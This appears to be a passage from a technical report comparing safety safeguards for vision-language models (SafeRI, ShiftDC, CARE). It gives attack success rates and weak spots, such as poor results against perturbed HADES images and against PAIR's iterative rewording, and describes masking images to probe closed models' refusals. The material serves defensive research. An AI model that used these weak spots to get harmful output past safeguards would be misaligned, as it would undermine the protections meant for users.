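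In SafeRI, the method from Ma and colleagues, a small classifier reads the model's last hidden state before each new token (a word or piece of a word) and estimates the risk that the answer is about to become unsafe. If the estimate exceeds 80%, SafeRI switches on a set of extra weights for at least the next eight tokens. These weights were trained on answers that begin badly, stop and turn into a refusal. The correction starts one token late, so the answer can still contain a little unsafe text.

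| Safeguard | Model | Safety result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShiftDC | LLaVA-1.5 | ASR on MM-SafetyBench 78.2% → 14.5% | Response time 3.65 → 10.66 s, measured on LLaVA with Llama 2 |
| CARE | Qwen2.5-VL | ASR on MM-SafetyBench 36.3% → 8.7% | MM-Vet score down 5.7% |
| SafeRI | Qwen3.5-9B | Average safety score 86.6 → 88.9 | Response time 7.5 → 8.9 s on harmful requests |

The ShiftDC figures come from Jiang and colleagues, who tested it as a rival to DTR. ShiftDC did badly against perturbed HADES images, lowering LLaVA-1.5's ASR only from 75.3% to 61.3%. They suggest that a caption loses the subtle changes that make such an attack work. CARE handled perturbations well, lowering Qwen2.5-VL's rates from 50–75% to 2–14%. The paper's tables give two figures for LLaVA-OneVision's vulnerability to JailBreakV-28K before the repair, 45.7% and 22.0%, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.

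SafeRI's gain is small partly because Qwen3.5-9B was already fairly safe. Keeping the same extra weights switched on all the time raised the safety score slightly further, to 89.4, but lowered the average on three general tests from 67.9 to 60.4, while SafeRI kept it at 67.6. In several tests, about 4 to 8% of activations by SafeRI's classifier were mistakes made during harmless answers. SafeRI barely helped against PAIR, an attack that keeps rewording its request, lowering the success rate after ten attempts from 25.3% to 24.1%.

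A map of the picture can't separate the questions about standing "behind" and "beyond" the railing, because they share a picture, but monitoring the answers can help, since they can differ from the first sentence. Ma and colleagues tested their classifier on paired safe and unsafe openings to answers to the same prompt. It caught 92% of the unsafe ones, and 88.5% of its alarms were correct. On MSSBench, where a question's danger depends on the picture, SafeRI raised accuracy only from 52.3% to 56.9%, and guessing would score about 50%. A model that doesn't recognize the danger may write an unsafe answer that the classifier also misses.

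### Using the map to explain a decision

These results suggest that a safeguard could use the whole input to decide whether to refuse, and use the localization map only to show a reviewer which parts of the picture contributed to that decision. Mistakes in the map, whether missed tokens or wrongly flagged ones, would then not let an attack through or damage a user's picture.

It would also leave time for slower, more careful methods. EAGLE's search took about 258 seconds per caption, which is far too long to run on every request. If the safeguard stopped one request in 1,000 and ran EAGLE only on those, the average added time would be about 0.26 seconds per request, similar to GTM's. The system could also check each explanation by masking the flagged region, rerunning the decision and comparing the result with what happens when random regions of the same size are masked.

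The heatmap must be able to highlight nothing. If the request is harmful but the picture is blank, a map that always has a hottest point would send the reviewer to the wrong place. The system should therefore first measure how much the decision depends on the picture, for example by replacing it with a blank one. A convincing but wrong map shown to a reviewer can still do harm, particularly if someone uses it to justify a ban or a report to the police.

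### Closed models

A company that runs a closed model can read its hidden states, attention weights and gradients, so it could use any of these safeguards. The published tests all used open models and don't show whether Anthropic, Google or OpenAI use a region-level image safeguard in their leading models.

Outsiders can cover parts of a picture and check whether a refusal disappears. This shows which regions affect the response of the system as a whole, but it can't show whether the refusal came from a region-level safeguard, a filter that judges the entire picture, or the model's own training.
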